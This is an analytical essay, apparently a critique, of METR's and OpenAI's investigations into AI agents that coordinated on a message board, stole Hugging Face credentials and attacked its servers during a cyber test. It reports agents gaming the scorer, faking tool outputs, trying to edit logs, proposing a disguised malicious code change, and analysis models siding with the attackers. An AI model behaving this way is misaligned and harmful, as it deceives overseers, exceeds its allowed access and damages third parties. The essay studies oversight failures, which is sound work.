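The sample is also limited to agents that joined once the attack was under way. Two days earlier, the agent that created the board had started the search for Hugging Face credentials because it wanted to see a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. Its reasons may have differed from those of the hundreds of agents that followed. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. That discovery probably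 prompted many of them to join, whatever they then hoped to find.

The agents' actions give METR's conclusion some support beyond their stated reasons. They could already produce the flags, so an agent that wanted only a flag did not need to attack anyone. Some agents also set up ways to send information about the scorer back to the board after their own runs had ended, which put their own tasks at risk and could help only other agents. This is good evidence that agents wanted to understand the scorer, but not that they attacked Hugging Face for that reason.

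An agent that expected the causal check might still have wanted to steal a complete solution, because it could then have retrieved the flag in the approved way. But an impossible task has no solution to steal, and METR found that many agents were already confident that theirs was impossible. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no model had solved. An unsolved task may still have a solution, though, so some agents could reasonably have hoped to find one.

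Nobody tested the motive by experiment. METR could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. A test could restart agents just before they joined the attack and tell some of them, truthfully, that the scorer checked only the flag. If those agents submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, their belief about the scorer would be a tested cause, much like the causes Anthropic tested by resampling Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but METR reports no such test on it, and a result for Sol might not apply to the model that drove the attack.

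In one relevant experiment, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The setup clearly mattered, but the experiment does not show whether the agents were targeting solutions or the scorer.

### OpenAI's account of the motive

Early public accounts described the attack as theft. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the goal as stealing test solutions. OpenAI largely kept to this explanation in its technical report, published the same day as METR's. It wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal them.

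OpenAI's shorter post is less consistent. It calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, but later says that in many cases reasoning about the supposed grader caused agents to keep attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. The later passage agrees with METR. However, the word "caused" is stronger than the evidence, because OpenAI reports no experiment that changed what the agents believed about the grader.

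Each explanation may fit different agents, or the same agent at different times. METR's is better documented because METR roughly counted the motives, while OpenAI published no such count. Even if the two explanations fully agreed, that would be weak confirmation, because both organizations relied on the same reasoning text and OpenAI drew partly on METR's work.

The difference affects what would prevent a repeat. If agents attack to get answers, a developer can keep solutions away from any system they might reach. This would do little to stop agents that are trying to satisfy a grader that doesn't exist. Describing the scoring accurately and letting agents report that a task is impossible would help more in that case. OpenAI plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely, which should help in either case.

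### Falsified transcripts

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked the output of a tool call. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed at least one case METR already knew of. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

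METR looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. It argues that tampering without leaving a trace is far beyond these simple tests, so if agents had reached that level, some cases of intermediate severity should have turned up. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that the models doing the search could have detected the intermediate cases.

Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries. Some edited log files within their reach, but the transcripts METR read did not come from those files, and METR had seen no successful change to the transcripts by 13 July. Ordinary faults did remove material, and METR estimates that sandbox resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

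Agents could have changed old messages on the board fairly easily before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because on 19 July they had gained administrator control of the system that ran the package store. METR considers such tampering unlikely, since agents had little reason to do it and the earlier attempts it saw had failed, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

OpenAI's technical report is hard to reconcile with METR's 7% figure. OpenAI wrote that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but it supplied the transcripts in which METR found false results. OpenAI may have meant a different log or a different group of attempts, but neither organization explains the discrepancy.

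By contrast, METR found no sign that agents had disguised their reasoning. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read those passages. They may therefore have been more candid in their declared reasons than in some of the tool results, which would normally count as observed. But a candid account can still leave out the real cause, as in the hint tests.

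### One model's reading of another model's reasons

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators could read only selected parts. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 of computation and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR writes that it had to defer to them "to a substantial extent".

They made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.

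The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change. Anthropic's monitor had failed similarly when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated.

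GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch it lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed any lies. This is a serious gap in the method, but it gives no particular reason to doubt the finding on motive. A model trying to protect the attackers would gain little by reporting that they wanted to fool the scorer rather than steal answers, since both are cheating.

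Ordinary misreading is the more likely problem. The figures for motive are one model's interpretation of the reasons other models gave for their own actions. People could have labelled the same 100 agents without seeing the model's labels, and the rate of disagreement would have shown how far to trust the 60 to 30 split. This would have been slow, because short passages were hard to interpret without their context, but 100 cases is manageable. A model from another developer could have been a further check.

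### The dispute over access

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start date. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

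The last exclusion matters for motive because OpenAI's own review found that training had reinforced serious forms of unauthorized communication between agents, which rose sharply during a training run that contributed to the research model. An agent's transcript begins after its training ends, so an agent that writes that it wants to help its peers may have no way to trace that tendency to its training.

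OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI published less of this evidence itself. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's technical report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, though OpenAI's shorter post does include some.

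Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates and the questions, could redact material, and could decide whether to invite the same researchers again. The terms also fell short of what METR had asked for in July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour.

METR had partly answered this objection in a footnote to its report. METR took no payment but accepted the computing credits. It acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies, that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators, and that these concerns had influenced its decisions when drafting, editing and redacting the report, but it stood by its substantive claims.

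METR deserves credit for the admission, but readers can't tell which passages it affected. OpenAI did invite the researchers back twice and gave them a nearly complete set of transcripts, which led to the discovery of the false tool results. The lack of access to the research model weakens the finding on motive more than the redactions do, because even a full set of quotations would contain only declared reasons.

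### Records beyond the agents' reach

To tell whether a tool result was genuine, METR needed a log of what each sandbox had run, made by a program outside the sandbox. OpenAI is adding this kind of monitoring to the machines that host the sandboxes. The program would also have to send the log off the host machine immediately, since agents took control of one such machine on 19 July. METR argued in October that developers should protect these monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

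Regular copies of the message board, stored where agents could not write, would have shown whether anyone edited it before 20 July. A hash chain with its latest hash stored elsewhere would have shown the same. Server logs could have provided exact times in place of METR's estimates. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which confirmed that the estimates were usually close, but said it could not reconstruct the rest in the time available.

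Hugging Face's own records are the best available check on what the agents were looking for. According to The Decoder, the company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An investigator could sort the searches and downloads by whether they targeted the scorer's code or solutions to an agent's own task. The result might still be ambiguous. OpenAI reports that agents took four private code repositories and private files from CyberGym, a related test, and an agent might have wanted such files for either purpose.

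None of these logs could show whether the agents would have attacked without their false belief about the grader. Finding out would require the experiment METR could not run. OpenAI's technical report says the company moved the research model to restricted storage, so the experiment may still be possible.
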